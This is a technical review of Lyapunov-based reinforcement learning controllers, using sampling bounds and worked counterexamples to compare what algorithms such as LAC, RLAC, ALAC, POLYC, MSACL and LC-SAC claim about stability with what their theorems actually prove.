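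Training creates a further problem, because Hoeffding's inequality requires the policy, L and α3 to be fixed before the trajectories are sampled. L-REINFORCE adjusts the policy and L to its samples and stops when the samples satisfy the condition. If each of 100 rounds had an independent 5% chance of passing by accident, the probability of at least one accidental pass would be 99.4%. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, point out a related gap in several earlier data-driven methods: a bound for one fixed function does not automatically cover a function selected using the same data.

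One remedy is a held-out test on new trajectories. The other is to prove a bound that holds for all candidate functions at once, which requires more samples when the family of candidates is richer. Wu and colleagues take the second approach for barrier functions, which are related to Lyapunov functions and show that a system stays inside a safe set. They assume that the dynamics are known and that the distribution of disturbances is unknown but can be sampled independently. With confidence at least 1 − δ over the sampled disturbances, if their procedure accepts, the system stays in the safe set for k steps with probability at least 1 − ε. Here δ allows for an unrepresentative sample, and ε (which is unrelated to the margin in (26)) allows for unlucky future disturbances.

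For a frozen policy with unknown dynamics, Hoeffding's inequality can give a similar statement about cost without any L. An evaluator chooses T and c̄, runs M new trajectories from the starting distribution ρ, and averages the cost, clipped at c̄, over all T steps. With 95% confidence, the true average of the clipped cost over those steps is at most the measured average plus c̄√(3.0/(2M)). For c̄ = 1, this margin is 0.27 with 20 trajectories and 0.01 with about 15,000. With the paper's c̄ of 1,000, the margin for 20 trajectories is about 274, which is useless for a system whose starting cost is around 1.

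This bound holds for any closed loop, but it covers only the average cost over the chosen starts and horizon. If 1% of starts have the maximum cost of 1 at every step and all others have zero cost, the average is only 0.01. The bound also does not limit the cost after step T. A stronger guarantee requires an assumption like the one about κ, and κ cannot be determined from the trajectories because it depends on how the system behaves after they end.

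In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) consider the usual safety guarantees "generally infeasible" from samples alone, even over a finite horizon, when both the dynamics and the disturbances are unknown. They therefore offer a probabilistic guarantee for a single step. Han and colleagues have equally little information about the system, but their theorem is about the limit as time goes to infinity.

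## Decrease on average, at sampled states and at every state

A controller has to work over whole trajectories, but a decrease condition concerns single steps. How much the condition implies about trajectories depends on the states at which it holds. The claims that algorithms and theorems make about L range from weak to strong:

1. L falls on average over some distribution of states.
2. L falls at each of n sampled states.
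3. L falls everywhere in a region except on a set of small volume.
4. L falls at every state of a region that contains a sublevel set of L.

Here L "falls" if it drops by at least α3 times the cost. If L falls at every state, the other three claims follow. Those three are only loosely ordered by strength, since L could fall everywhere outside a small set of states but rise so much on that set that its average rises.

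A made-up system without noise shows how far apart these claims are. The state x lies between 0 and 2, and the next state is

- x itself, if x is within 0.001 of 1.5;
- 0.5x, if x has any other value below 1.6;
- 1.5, if x is 1.6 or more.

Let L = c = x² and α3 = 0.1, so the pointwise condition requires L to fall by at least 10% per step. Halving x lowers L by 75%. States from 1.6 upwards move to 1.5, which lowers L from at least 2.56 to 2.25, a fall of at least 12%. The condition fails only between 1.499 and 1.501, where the state does not move. These states make up 0.1% of the interval (0.002 out of 2), but every start from 1.6 upwards also gets stuck at 1.5. The two groups together cover 0.402 out of 2, so 20.1% of all starts never get near zero.

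### The average over a distribution

If x is uniform between 0 and 2, the average cost is 4/3. After one step, the average of L is

½(0.341 + 0.003 + 0.900) ≈ 0.622,

where the terms come from the halving rule, the standstill near 1.5 and the jump to 1.5. L therefore falls by 0.711 on average. This is 53% of the average cost, so the averaged condition holds for every α3 up to about 0.53, although a fifth of the starts fail.

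This implies only that the average of L falls in the first step from a uniform start. After that step, a fifth of the probability is at or near 1.5, and the largest admissible α3 drops to 0.20. One step later it is 0.06, so the condition with α3 = 0.1 no longer holds. The average cost levels off at 0.201 × 2.25, or about 0.45. Condition (2) would reveal the problem, because it averages over the long-run distribution, under which L does not fall on average. An average over any other distribution, such as that of a replay buffer, can miss it.

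Longer episodes shift the average towards the long-run behaviour. An episode of T steps from x = 2 has one transition from 2 to 1.5 and T − 1 transitions from 1.5 to itself. The changes in L plus α3 times the costs add up to

−1.75 + 0.1(4 + 2.25(T − 1)).

For T = 5 the total is −0.45, and the episode passes the averaged test. For T = 10 it is +0.675, and the episode fails. The large drop in the first step offsets six steps of standstill, so the total reaches zero at T = 7. With uniform starts, the converging episodes lower the average, so the test fails only with longer episodes and still passes with episodes of 17 steps.

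### Each sampled state on its own

A stricter test requires L to decrease at every sampled state, so a single violation fails it. If L does not decrease on 0.1% of the sampled region, n independent uniform samples all miss those states with probability 0.999ⁿ.

| Samples | Chance that all miss the bad set | Share of bad states that the test rules out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 77% | above 1.2% |
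| 1,000 | 37% | above 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 5% | above 0.1% |

A single batch of LAC's size would therefore usually pass. The last column comes from the same formula. If a share ε of the states is bad, n samples all pass with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the test rules out any ε that makes this probability less than 5%. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a 2026 survey, calls ε the violation level. Guarantees of this type always come with both a violation level and a confidence level.

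<br>

Like the bounds from Hoeffding's inequality, the formula holds only for an L fixed before sampling. It also limits the share of bad states but not the harm they do. In *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), which trains certificates for randomly disturbed systems in continuous time, the sampled constraints can fail on a set of probability at most ε. The paper states that its bound on the chance of reaching a target safely holds only if the constraints are also true on that set.

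More samples do not always reveal where the decrease fails. Suppose the bad set shrinks to the single point 1.5. Uniform samples then miss it with probability one, however many there are, yet every trajectory that starts at 1.6 or above still gets stuck. *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Hybrid Systems* (2020) warns that, for systems that switch between several rules, a function that decreases at all samples need not be a Lyapunov function, even as the number of samples approaches infinity. Its method keeps adding samples and refining the set of candidate functions until it finds a valid one.

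For some classes of systems, sampling is less likely to miss states where L fails to decrease. *Data Driven Stability Analysis of Black-box Switched Linear Systems* (Kenanian, Balkan and colleagues, 2018) derives probabilistic stability guarantees from a finite number of random observations. The systems it studies apply one of several matrices at each step. Under any one matrix, scaling the state scales the next state by the same factor, so if a quadratic L falls at one state, it also falls at every nonzero multiple of that state. Such a system therefore cannot have a trap that exists only near 1.5.

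### Following trajectories instead of single steps

In the example, trajectories reveal the fault with far fewer samples than isolated transitions do. A two-step trajectory from a uniformly random start has a 20.1% chance of reaching the bad set, so 14 such trajectories all miss it with probability 0.799¹⁴, or about 4%. Their 28 transitions are as likely to reveal the fault as 3,000 isolated ones, provided that the test checks each transition separately instead of averaging them.

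This happens because the closed loop leads trajectories into the bad set. A tiny bad set is dangerous when many trajectories enter it, and those same trajectories reveal it. If the rule also halved x when x is 1.6 or more, only starts inside the bad set would get stuck. Long rollouts would then find the fault no sooner than single steps, but the fault would affect only 0.1% of starts.

In *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020) analyze whole trajectories in continuous time. They require the decrease to hold with a safety margin along n sampled trajectories, and define the error as the probability that a new trajectory violates the condition at any point. For a function with k effective parameters, this error shrinks in proportion to k/n, apart from logarithmic factors. In the example, this error would be 20.1%, the share of starts that fail, whereas the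 error for single states is 0.1%.

Boffi and colleagues also use their bound to derive one on the volume of the region where the condition fails. This step assumes incremental stability, meaning roughly that trajectories from different starts converge towards each other. If the target is an equilibrium, the trajectory that starts there stays there, so all the others must converge to it. The assumption therefore already implies that the target is stable. The result is still useful for obtaining a certificate for a system known to be stable, and Boffi and colleagues use such certificates for adaptive control.

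*Data-driven computation of invariant sets of discrete time-invariant black-box systems* (Wang and Jungers, 2019) presents a related method that uses long trajectories to find initial states from which the system never leaves a safe region. The method draws N initial states uniformly and records t*, the last time at which any of their trajectories leaves the region. With high confidence, few of the trajectories that stay inside for t* steps will leave later. To keep that share to at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, the method needs 2,995 initial states, compared with 9,899 under the paper's first, simpler bound.

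However, no finite run can show that a trajectory never leaves the region. Wang and Jungers count a trajectory as staying if it remains in the region for a long horizon and close to its own past path. They also consider almost-invariant sets, which only a small share of states leave in one step. Almost-invariance alone allows the same kind of failure as the worked example. If the bad states in that example jumped out of the interval instead of standing still, only 0.1% of states would leave in one step, but 20.1% would leave within two.

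Rollouts can miss a fault because of where they start. If all training episodes start between 0 and 1, no trajectory visits the bad set, whatever its length. The horizon can also be too short to reach the fault. Outside the bad set, L falls by at least 10% per step, so a trajectory from x = 2 might take only a few steps to reach a trap at 1.5, but up to 101 steps to reach one at 0.01.

Exploration noise can also hide a trap. Suppose training adds noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each next state. A step from above 1.6 then has only a 0.8% chance of landing in the bad set, and the noise almost always pushes the state out again at the next step. If the user switches the noise off after training, every start from 1.6 upwards gets stuck.

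### When small violations are harmless

Even an exact bound on the volume of the bad set implies little about trajectories if the map can squeeze many states into a small region. If one step never compresses volume by more than a factor of 2, the states that enter the bad set after exactly k steps cover at most 2ᵏ times its volume. For a bad set of 0.1%, these bounds add up to more than 100% after nine steps. A system that converges to a point has to compress volume, so bounds of this kind soon become useless.

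According to *Results on Lyapunov-Like Functions for Almost Global Convergence in Discrete-Time Systems*, existing theorems on convergence from almost every start require a nonsingular map, one that never sends a set of positive volume into a set of zero volume. The worked example violates this because it sends every state from 1.6 to 2 to a single point. Spreading the points where these states land evenly between 1.4995 and 1.5005 would make the map nonsingular, but all the trapped starts would stay trapped.

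Liu, Liberzon and Zharnitsky (2020), in *Almost Lyapunov functions for nonlinear systems*, prove that small violations are harmless under stronger conditions. Their systems run in continuous time, so f(x) is now the velocity of the state, and L̇ is the rate at which L changes along a trajectory. The theorem covers a bounded region D where L lies between two positive values c₁ and c₂, which leaves out a neighbourhood of the target. L should fall at a rate of more than aL, for some a > 0, and the bad set consists of all states in D where it does not. The theorem assumes that

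- f and the slope of L are Lipschitz, meaning that they change by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance;
- f is not zero anywhere in D;
- L never rises faster than ac₁, the slowest fall required in D.

There is then a limit on the volume of each connected piece of the bad set. If every piece has a volume of at most ε, below that limit, trajectories that start slightly inside the outer boundary never leave through it. After a finite time they stay where

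L ≤ c₁ + hε^(1/d) + gε,

with d the number of state variables and g and h constants computed from the system. L may fall too slowly in a piece or even rise there. The number of pieces and their total volume have no limit of their own, because a trajectory recovers between one piece and the next.

The proof turns a limit on volume into a limit on time:

1. L̇ changes by at most A = M₁K + M₂v_max per unit of distance. Here K is the Lipschitz constant of f, v_max is the top speed, M₁ is the steepest slope of L, and M₂ is the Lipschitz constant of that slope. Around a state where L̇ is clearly too high, there must therefore be a whole ball of bad states.
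2. A trajectory that passes through such states sweeps out a tube inside the bad piece. The tube cannot have more volume than the piece, and the trajectory moves at some minimum speed, so it has to leave soon. The Lipschitz constant and the minimum speed also limit how sharply it can turn, which keeps it from circling inside the piece without sweeping out new volume.
3. L is falling when the trajectory enters and leaves this part of the piece, and L̇ can change only gradually in between. If the visit is short enough, L is lower at the end than at the beginning.
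4. Between visits L keeps falling, so the trajectory reaches the inner boundary despite temporary rises.

In Liu and colleagues' example, a state in the plane spirals towards the origin, except in a disc of radius 0.01 around the point (0.8, 0), where it can drift outwards. L is the squared distance from the origin, a is 2, and D is the ring between distances 0.7 and 1. The proof gives two limits for the disc's area, 0.000386 and 0.000395. The text uses the larger where the theorem requires the smaller, but the actual area, 0.000314, is below both.

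The theorem's formulas imply that every trajectory that starts within about 0.99 of the origin ends up within about 0.715 of it. Liu and colleagues print 0.7044 instead of 0.715 because their example uses a smaller value for hε^(1/d) than the formula gives. The state in this system actually converges to the origin, since L falls at the full rate everywhere inside the ring. The theorem does not imply this convergence, because its assumptions don't cover states with L below c₁.

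A second theorem gives convergence to the target itself. It applies the first theorem to ever smaller regions, so the permitted volume of a bad piece must shrink to zero as the pieces get closer to the target. *On Almost Lyapunov Functions for Systems with Inputs* (Liu and Liberzon, 2019) directly limits how long any trajectory can stay in the bad region. If this limit is short enough, the system converges exponentially from every starting state.

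### Jumps, resting points and unknown constants

The Almost Lyapunov theorem doesn't cover the map with the trap at 1.5, for three reasons. The map runs in discrete time, so a state can land in the middle of a bad set without first passing through the area around it. The map also jumps at 1.6 and at both edges of the bad set, so it has no Lipschitz constant. Finally, the state rests at 1.5, where a continuous-time system would have zero velocity. Liu and colleagues call the nonzero-velocity condition crucial, because a trajectory that starts at a resting point other than the intended one stays there, however small the bad set around it. Chang and Gao (2021), in *Stabilizing Neural Control Using Self-Learned Almost Lyapunov Critics*, apply the theorem to trained critics but omit this condition when they state the theorem.

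In discrete time, a Lipschitz bound would limit how large a violation a narrow bad set can contain, by a simple argument that Liu and colleagues do not give. Let Δ(x) be the change in L plus α3 times the cost. At x = 1.5, Δ is 0.225. If Δ could change by at most 10 per unit of distance, it would stay positive for at least 0.0225 on either side of 1.5, so the bad set would be at least 0.045 wide instead of 0.002. Under the same bound, a bad interval only 0.002 wide could contain no violation larger than 0.01. The next value of L would then be at most 0.9L + 0.01 at every state, so L would settle at 0.1 or below, which puts x within about 0.32 of zero.

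A Lipschitz constant can strengthen a test on samples in the same way. As *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* explains, it can remove the violation level from the guarantee, although a confidence level remains if the samples are random.

Such constants are seldom available in model-free learning. The rate at which f changes between two nearby transitions gives a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant, but the theorem requires an upper bound over all states. In Liu and colleagues' example, the constant is about 91 because of the small disc, which covers 0.02% of the ring. Outside the disc it is 2.24. A learner whose samples all missed the disc would underestimate the constant by a factor of 40 and so greatly overestimate the violations that the theorem allows. For walking robots, the constant may be very large or may not exist, because a foot's velocity changes almost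 instantly when it hits the ground.

The permitted volume also shrinks quickly with the number of state variables. In the planar example, the smaller limit is about 0.024% of the ring's area. Showing with 95% confidence that the bad states cover less than this would take about 12,400 uniform samples with no violations. With the same constants but twelve state variables, the number in a standard quadrotor model, it would take around 10³¹ samples.

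### Every state of a region

If the map with the trap also halved x near 1.5, L would fall by at least 10% at every state between 0 and 2. After t steps, L would then be at most 4 × 0.9ᵗ from every start, or about 0.02 after 50 steps. This bound would hold without a confidence level or an assumption about where trajectories start, but establishing it requires a proof that covers the states between test points. Grids and solvers can provide such a proof only with a model or a bound on rates of change.

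The next state must also stay in the region where the decrease holds. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) requires this in addition to the decrease at each state, and its verification procedure returns the level of a certified sublevel set.

For the original map, with the trap in place, no proof can cover the whole interval, but a proof can cover the states below 1.499. These states form a sublevel set of L that contains no bad states, and they all converge to zero. This certifies 74.95% of the interval, while the true region of attraction is 79.9%. The difference is the starts between 1.501 and 1.6, which also converge, but every sublevel set of L that contains them also contains the trap.

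## How later algorithms change the critic and the constraint

Algorithms related to LAC, including later ones, still train an actor against a network, L, whose output should decrease along trajectories. They change what L learns and how the constraint treats increases in L. Two of them, from 2019 and 2023, still average the change in L over all states, so a decrease at some states can offset an increase at others. The others penalise each sampled increase separately, so their condition applies at each sampled state instead of to the average. To certify a region, their theory would also have to cover the states between the samples.

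### An adversary in the average

*H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) presents the Robust Lyapunov-based Actor-Critic (RLAC), which trains the controller against disturbances. H∞ control is a branch of control theory that limits the worst-case damage from a disturbance. In RLAC, a second network, the disturber, outputs a disturbance w at each state to maximize the cost minus η²‖w‖, where η is a constant. The critic fits a sum of costs over a short horizon, like LAC's target (9).

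The theorem keeps the bounds (1) and replaces (2) with

E_μ[E[L(s') | s] − L(s)] < E_μ[η‖w‖ − (α3 + 1)c],

which must hold for every disturbance up to a given size. It concludes that the undisturbed system is stable and that a disturbance raises the cost by a factor of at most η/(α3 + 1). As in LAC's theorem, the left side is zero because μ is stationary. What remains is that the average cost is less than η/(α3 + 1) times the average disturbance, which is the conclusion again in averaged form.

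The strict inequality also causes a problem when w = 0, a case that the theorem includes and its proof uses to show stability. The condition then becomes 0 < −(α3 + 1)E_μ[c], which no system can satisfy because the cost is never negative. Replacing < with ≤ would fix this, but the condition would then be equivalent to zero average cost, as in LAC.

In training, the bracket that λ multiplies is L_c(s', a') − L_c(s, a) + (α3 + 1)c − η²‖w‖. If the critic is exact, the two sums of costs cancel except at their ends, and the bracket becomes

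E[c_{t+N+1}] + α3 c_t − η²‖w‖.

The constraint therefore limits the cost relative to the disturbance and no longer requires any quantity to decrease. The actor's gradient has the same three terms as LAC's (14). The disturber can influence the actor only through λ and the disturbed transitions it adds to the replay buffer.

Han and colleagues compared RLAC on CartPole with SAC, two model-based controllers, and RARL, an earlier method that also trains against an adversary. They used ten random seeds and 500 episodes per trained policy. Disturbances in training stayed below 5 and control forces below 20. In the tests, RLAC usually recovered from pushes of four to six times the largest control force, while the other methods almost always let the pole fall. RLAC also kept the pole up for most combinations of pole length (0.2 to 2.0) and cart mass (0.4 to 2.0), although it had trained only with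 a length of 0.5 and a mass of 1.

RLAC and RARL both used an adversary, and the RARL version trained its policy with SAC, so the adversary alone cannot explain RLAC's lead. The short-horizon critic could explain it, as it could in LAC's own CartPole tests.

### Constants that follow the multiplier

*A Policy Optimization Method Towards Optimal-time Stability* (2023) presents the Adaptive Lyapunov-based Actor-Critic (ALAC), whose critic learns the discounted cost-to-go. The theorem behind it adds two conditions to the bounds in (1), with positive constants k and ω (the paper writes λ for ω):

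L(s) ≥ c(s) + ω E[L(s') | s] for every s,

E_μ[E[L(s') | s] − L(s)] ≤ −k E_μ[L(s) − ω E[L(s') | s]].

The proof in the appendix contains the cancellation derived earlier for LAC: because the average of L is finite, "the left side of Equation (20) is zero", where (20) is the averaged condition above. The paper uses this as a step towards stability and does not discuss what it means for the condition. The same cancellation reduces the right side to −k(1 − ω)E_μ[L], so for any k and any ω below 1, the condition holds exactly when the long-run average of L is zero.

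At ω = 1 the averaged condition becomes 0 ≤ 0, and the pointwise condition becomes E[L(s') | s] − L(s) ≤ −c(s). The pointwise condition is then the hypothesis of the pointwise lemma in Tian's appendix with α3 = 1, and it would prove stability. But ALAC keeps ω at or below γ, and in that range the discounted cost-to-go satisfies the pointwise condition for every policy that makes it finite, including the divergent rule x' = 1.1x with cost |x| and γ = 0.9.

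During training, ALAC sets k = 1 − λ and ω to the smaller of λ and γ, where λ is the multiplier. For λ up to γ, the bracket in its constraint is then

(1 − λ + λ²)L_c(s', a') − λL_c(s, a).

The multiplier λ stops changing when the average value of L at the next step is λ/(1 − λ + λ²) times its average at the present step. If L halves at each step, λ settles at about 0.38, and if L falls by 1% per step, it settles at about 0.90. A lower settled value therefore means that L falls faster on the batch. Unlike LAC's multiplier, λ does not drop to zero while L is still positive, so training always pushes the actor at least slightly to reduce the cost.

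The same rule makes the constraint a poor test of stability. If the cost never falls, λ rises to 1 and k drops to 0, which leaves L_c(s', a') − L_c(s, a). For a policy whose cost stays constant forever, this difference is zero and the constraint holds.

The paper compares ALAC with six other algorithms on ten simulated robot tasks, using five random seeds. The comparison includes LAC with two values of α3. The table gives the total costs in the paper's units.

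| Task | SAC | LAC, α3 = 0.1 | LAC, α3 = 1 | ALAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 22.7 | 31.0 | 31.5 | 26.2 |
| Sphere following a circle | 111.8 | 958.6 | 112.0 | 111.1 |
| HalfCheetah | 16.6 | 119.5 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Swimmer | 53.7 | 47.5 | 44.8 | 44.6 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 155.2 | 166.9 | 125.6 | 101.0 |
| Humanoid | 441.9 | 431.3 | 368.3 | 354.6 |
| Minitaur | 692.2 | 612.2 | 666.6 | 493.0 |
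| Space arm, fixed goal | 8.9 | 35.2 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| Space arm, random goal | 38.4 | 33.9 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Space robot with two arms | 36.1 | 66.3 | 63.6 | 26.1 |

ALAC has the lowest cost of all the methods in seven tasks. SAC beats it in CartPole, and TNLF, another Lyapunov-based method, beats it in Humanoid and Minitaur.

In the two LAC columns, the strict version has the lower cost in eight tasks, in some by a factor of ten or more, yet it keeps violating its own stability condition on many tasks. In these experiments, LAC often controls best when it violates that condition. As in Staa's gene-network runs, a strict α3 seems to help by keeping λ high, which keeps up the pressure to reduce the cost.

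The paper also reports how much each algorithm violates its own stability condition. Because these conditions differ, a lower value for ALAC than for LAC does not show that ALAC's closed loop is more stable.

ALAC changes the critic network so that L is zero at the target, which LAC's network does not ensure. The formula suggested in the appendix multiplies the network's outputs by D/(D + ε), where D is the sum of the state's deviations from the target and ε is a small constant. As printed, the formula also makes L zero, rather than positive, at other states where the deviations cancel, for example 0.5 and −0.5.

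"Optimal-time stability" in the title means reaching the target as quickly as possible and staying there. The theorem does not cover how long this takes. The appendix offers an analogy to a lemma from continuous-time tracking, in which a quantity W reaches a reference R in finite time if W's rate of change is at most −k(W − R). The lemma fails when R = 0 and W = e^(−kt), because W then meets the condition but never reaches zero.

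Two further theorems bound the error from finite samples, but neither gives a probability that the system is stable. One uses the same assumption about κ that the halving rule violates. The other is sound but loose. With γ = 0.995, k = 1, ω = 0 and a maximum cost of 1, it requires about 148,000 trajectories to ensure an error below 1 with 95% confidence.

### A critic that learns from violations

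Chang and Gao had already taken a different approach in 2021. Their algorithm, POLYC, gives the critic no costs to predict. The critic is an ordinary network that starts out random and learns by minimising a loss called the Lyapunov risk. At each sampled state the risk counts

max(−L(s), 0) + max(0, (L(s') − L(s))/Δt),

where Δt is the time between the two states, and L(0)² is added to the average. The first term penalises negative values, the second penalises rises, and L(0)² pulls L to zero at the target.

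The difference from LAC's average can be large. The earlier batch of 256 transitions passed LAC's test despite 56 violations of size 3. If these were rises in L with Δt = 1, their penalty would be 56 × 3/256, or about 0.66, because falls on other transitions cannot offset them. A risk of zero would mean that L did not rise on any sampled transition.

A true Lyapunov function has zero risk, but so does L = 0 everywhere, for every system and every policy. Shrinking any candidate towards zero also reduces the penalty. The tests of ALAC suggest that training can shrink the function this way in practice. In those tests, TNLF, whose loss resembles POLYC's, learned a function that quickly came close to zero and gave the policy little guidance.

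The actor follows proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. PPO favours actions with a high advantage Â, which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. POLYC replaces it with

(1 − β)Â + β min(0, −(L(s') − L(s))/Δt).

POLYC lowers an action's advantage if L rises after it, but adds no bonus if L falls. The weight β lies between 0 and 1. Since the stability term does not depend on the reward, POLYC can also train on tasks whose reward is unrelated to stability. On two simulated walking robots, Walker and Hopper, the reward was for speed and the critic was used to keep the body upright. POLYC typically learned faster than PPO, learned about as fast as SAC, and produced a better posture than either. LAC cannot be used on such tasks because its critic needs a stabilising cost.

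POLYC can estimate a region of attraction with the Almost Lyapunov theorem, which still applies when L does not fall fast enough in small parts of the state space. Chang and Gao divide the space into cells and check the change in L at the centre of each cell, again by finite differences. In principle, this could extend the result from sampled points to the whole region. However, the cells have to be small enough for the Lipschitz constant of L's rate of change, and Chang and Gao report neither a value for that constant nor the volume that the theorem would allow for each part where L does not fall fast enough.

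A finite difference also gives only the average rate of change of L over a step, so L could rise and fall again within the step. A grid over the quadrotor's twelve state variables would have 10¹² cells even with only ten cells per variable. The plots of where the condition holds are therefore evidence only about the tested points.

The plots compare four functions for a pendulum. POLYC's critic has a sublevel set with only a few violations, which are close to the target. LAC's critic satisfies the condition over more of the state space but has more violations near the target. A function fitted to a PPO policy has many violations, and a quadratic function computed for the linearised pendulum does not fit POLYC's controller.

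LAC's violations near the target are expected, because the true fall in L there is smaller than the critic's fitting errors and the effect of exploration noise. LAC's controller still stabilised the pendulum on every sampled trajectory, and Chang and Gao suggest that a better Lyapunov function may exist for this controller.

In the same task, SAC and PPO swung the pendulum down and round before bringing it upright, while POLYC and LAC brought it up directly. In a car-steering task, all the methods could follow the training path, but POLYC followed an unseen path better. Chang and Gao attribute this to the region of attraction around POLYC's path. They show the comparison as plotted trajectories and give no error values.

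### Learning from stored data

POLYC learns from recent trajectories of the current policy and so needs much fresh data. Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the Lyapunov risk to a replay buffer. Like LAC, they give the critic an action as a second input and compare L(s, a) for the recorded action with L(s', π(s')) for the current policy's action at the next state. They also require a minimum rate of decrease μ, so the penalty becomes

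max(0, (L(s', π(s')) − L(s, a))/Δt + μ).

Adding this term to SAC's actor loss gives LSAC, and adding a similar one to PPO's advantage gives LPPO.

The rate μ rules out L = 0, which now incurs a penalty of μ at every transition, but it also rules out most true Lyapunov functions. Under the halving rule the state never reaches zero, so a function that fell by a fixed amount at every step would eventually be negative. Gill and Constantiescu acknowledge that the loss with μ cannot reach zero and propose using the loss without μ to establish stability, but later they describe the loss with μ converging to zero as a certificate.

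The action input creates another way to get a low loss, which the paper does not consider. Let L(s, a) = M‖a − π(s)‖², where π(s) is the current policy's mean action and M is a large number. L is never negative, and it is zero when a = π(s). If the recorded actions differ from the current policy's, L falls on every stored transition, and a large enough M makes the drop as large as desired. L falls even if the state moves away from the target, because it measures only the difference between old and new actions. A low loss on stored data therefore does not show that the critic has learned anything about the system.

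In the experiments, the critic seems to have learned more than this. On a pendulum, with ten seeds and 100,000 training steps, LSAC reached a higher reward than SAC, LAC, POLYC and PPO, and reached it faster. Along simulated trajectories of the trained controllers, its critic violated the decrease condition less often than LAC's or POLYC's. Gill and Constantiescu say LSAC would have the largest region of attraction if the Almost Lyapunov conditions were validated, but they did not validate them.

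Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *MSACL*, use a stronger classical theorem. For a deterministic system, suppose that at every step along every trajectory

α1‖s‖² ≤ L(s) ≤ α2‖s‖² and L(s') ≤ (1 − α3)L(s).

Then the distance to the target at time t is at most √(α2/α1)·(1 − α3)^(t/2) times its starting value, which is exponential stability. The experiments use α1 = 1, α2 = 2 and α3 = 0.15.

MSACL stores windows of n consecutive steps. It labels the state k steps after the start of a window +1 if its distance from the target is within the bound above, and −1 otherwise. The critic's loss penalises L for not falling fast enough for states labelled +1, and for falling too fast for states labelled −1. This is meant to make the critic distinguish convergent stretches from others. A further loss keeps L between the two quadratic bounds.

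A critic with zero loss can therefore describe an unstable system correctly. If the state doubles at every step, all labels are −1, and L = ‖s‖² meets both bounds and rises, matching the labels. A closed loop could support a claim of stability only if all its labels were +1, and the claim would cover only the recorded windows.

With the published constants, short windows give weak labels. A state can be up to 30% further from the target after one step, or up to 2% further after four, and still get the label +1. A five-step window ends four steps after its start, so a state that doesn't move always counts as convergent. In a 20-step window, the distance must have dropped to 30% of its starting value by the end, 19 steps after the start.

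This may partly explain why longer windows worked better. On the quadrotor, MSACL failed with n = 1 and n = 5. It came within 0.05 of the reference from all 100 starts with n = 10, and within 0.01 with n = 15 and n = 20. But longer windows also supply more data. If the listed batch size of 256 counts windows, an update with n = 20 uses 5,120 transitions, while SAC uses 256.

To correct for data from old policies, MSACL weights each window by how likely the current policy is to take the recorded actions, relative to the policy that took them. It caps each step's ratio at 1 and multiplies the ratios. If every ratio is 0.8, a state 19 steps into the window has a weight of 1.4%. Long windows from old policies therefore have little influence, which reduces both the bias from old data and the benefit of storing it.

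MSACL's actor maximises SAC's objective plus a bonus for windows in which L falls faster than required. The reported results use the best of five training runs for each method, tested from 100 starts. MSACL brought the pendulum within 0.01 of the target from 98 starts, compared with 78 for LAC, 74 for SAC, 69 for POLYC and none for PPO. On a two-link robot arm, MSACL and LAC succeeded from all 100 starts and SAC from 67. These are good controllers, but MSACL's two failures on the pendulum mean that the closed loop is not exponentially stable on the whole set of starts, as Zhang and colleagues intended it to be.

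### A decrease predicted by a model

In *LC-SAC*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) derive a function V from a linear model instead of training a critic for stability. They fit the model to flights or runs recorded under a simple conventional controller. The model represents the tracking error by a longer vector z, which contains the error and some nonlinear functions of it, and predicts the next vector as Az + Bu, where u is the action. This idea comes from Koopman operator theory, which represents nonlinear systems by linear ones in more dimensions. The Riccati equation, a standard equation in linear control, then gives the quadratic function V = zᵀPz.

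The actor is trained as in SAC, with an added penalty wherever V(Az + Bu) exceeds V(z), where u is the current policy's action. The penalty averages the worst 25% of violations in each batch, so mild violations have less influence. Because the model predicts the next state, the comparison doesn't depend on old actions or the noise in a single recorded step.

The proof covers only the linear model. If V falls by at least a fraction η of its value at every state of a region, the model is exponentially stable there. But all the experiments use η = 0, which only requires that V not increase. A model whose state never moves meets this condition without converging, so the condition doesn't imply asymptotic stability, although Kushwaha and Biron write that it does. They also point out that a result for the real system would require analyzing the model's errors.

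Those errors are partly deliberate. The fitted matrix A has a mode that grows by 31% per step for CartPole and by 16% for the three-dimensional quadrotor. Kushwaha and Biron divide A by this growth factor before solving the Riccati equation, and the algorithm also uses the scaled matrix in the constraint. If a system has a single number z that grows by 31% per step when the controller does nothing, the scaled model predicts that z stays constant. The penalty is then zero because the predicted V does not rise, even though V rises by 72% in the real system.

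Another correction subtracts a constant from V so that V is zero at the target. When η = 0, this does not affect training, because the constant cancels in the difference between the two values of V.

### Claims beside proofs

| Algorithm | Wording in title or abstract | What the paper proves |
|---|---|---|
| RLAC | "provable robust stability guarantee" | Stability from an averaged condition that no system can meet as printed |
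| ALAC | "optimal-time stability" | Mean-cost convergence from a condition equivalent to it; nothing about time |
| POLYC | "enhance stability of neural controllers" | No new theorem; it applies the Almost Lyapunov theorem without its constants |
| LSAC, LPPO | "data efficient stability certificate" | No theorem |
| MSACL | "Exponentially Stabilizing Control" | The classical theorem, whose conditions training does not ensure |
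| LC-SAC | "monotonically decaying surrogate Lyapunov violations" | Exponential stability of a linear model, for a margin that the experiments set to zero |

None of these algorithms guarantees that a decrease in the Lyapunov critic at sampled states holds throughout a region of the real system. POLYC comes closest, because its theorem would guarantee this if someone supplied the missing constants and met the other conditions.

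Later authors are more open about the lack of formal guarantees. Gill and Constantiescu list the lack of theoretical support among their limitations, and Zhang and colleagues describe their certificates as empirical approximations without formal guarantees. Chang and Gao had made a related criticism in 2021, arguing that reducing the expected violation of a constraint does not easily translate into certifiable behaviour once a policy is in use.

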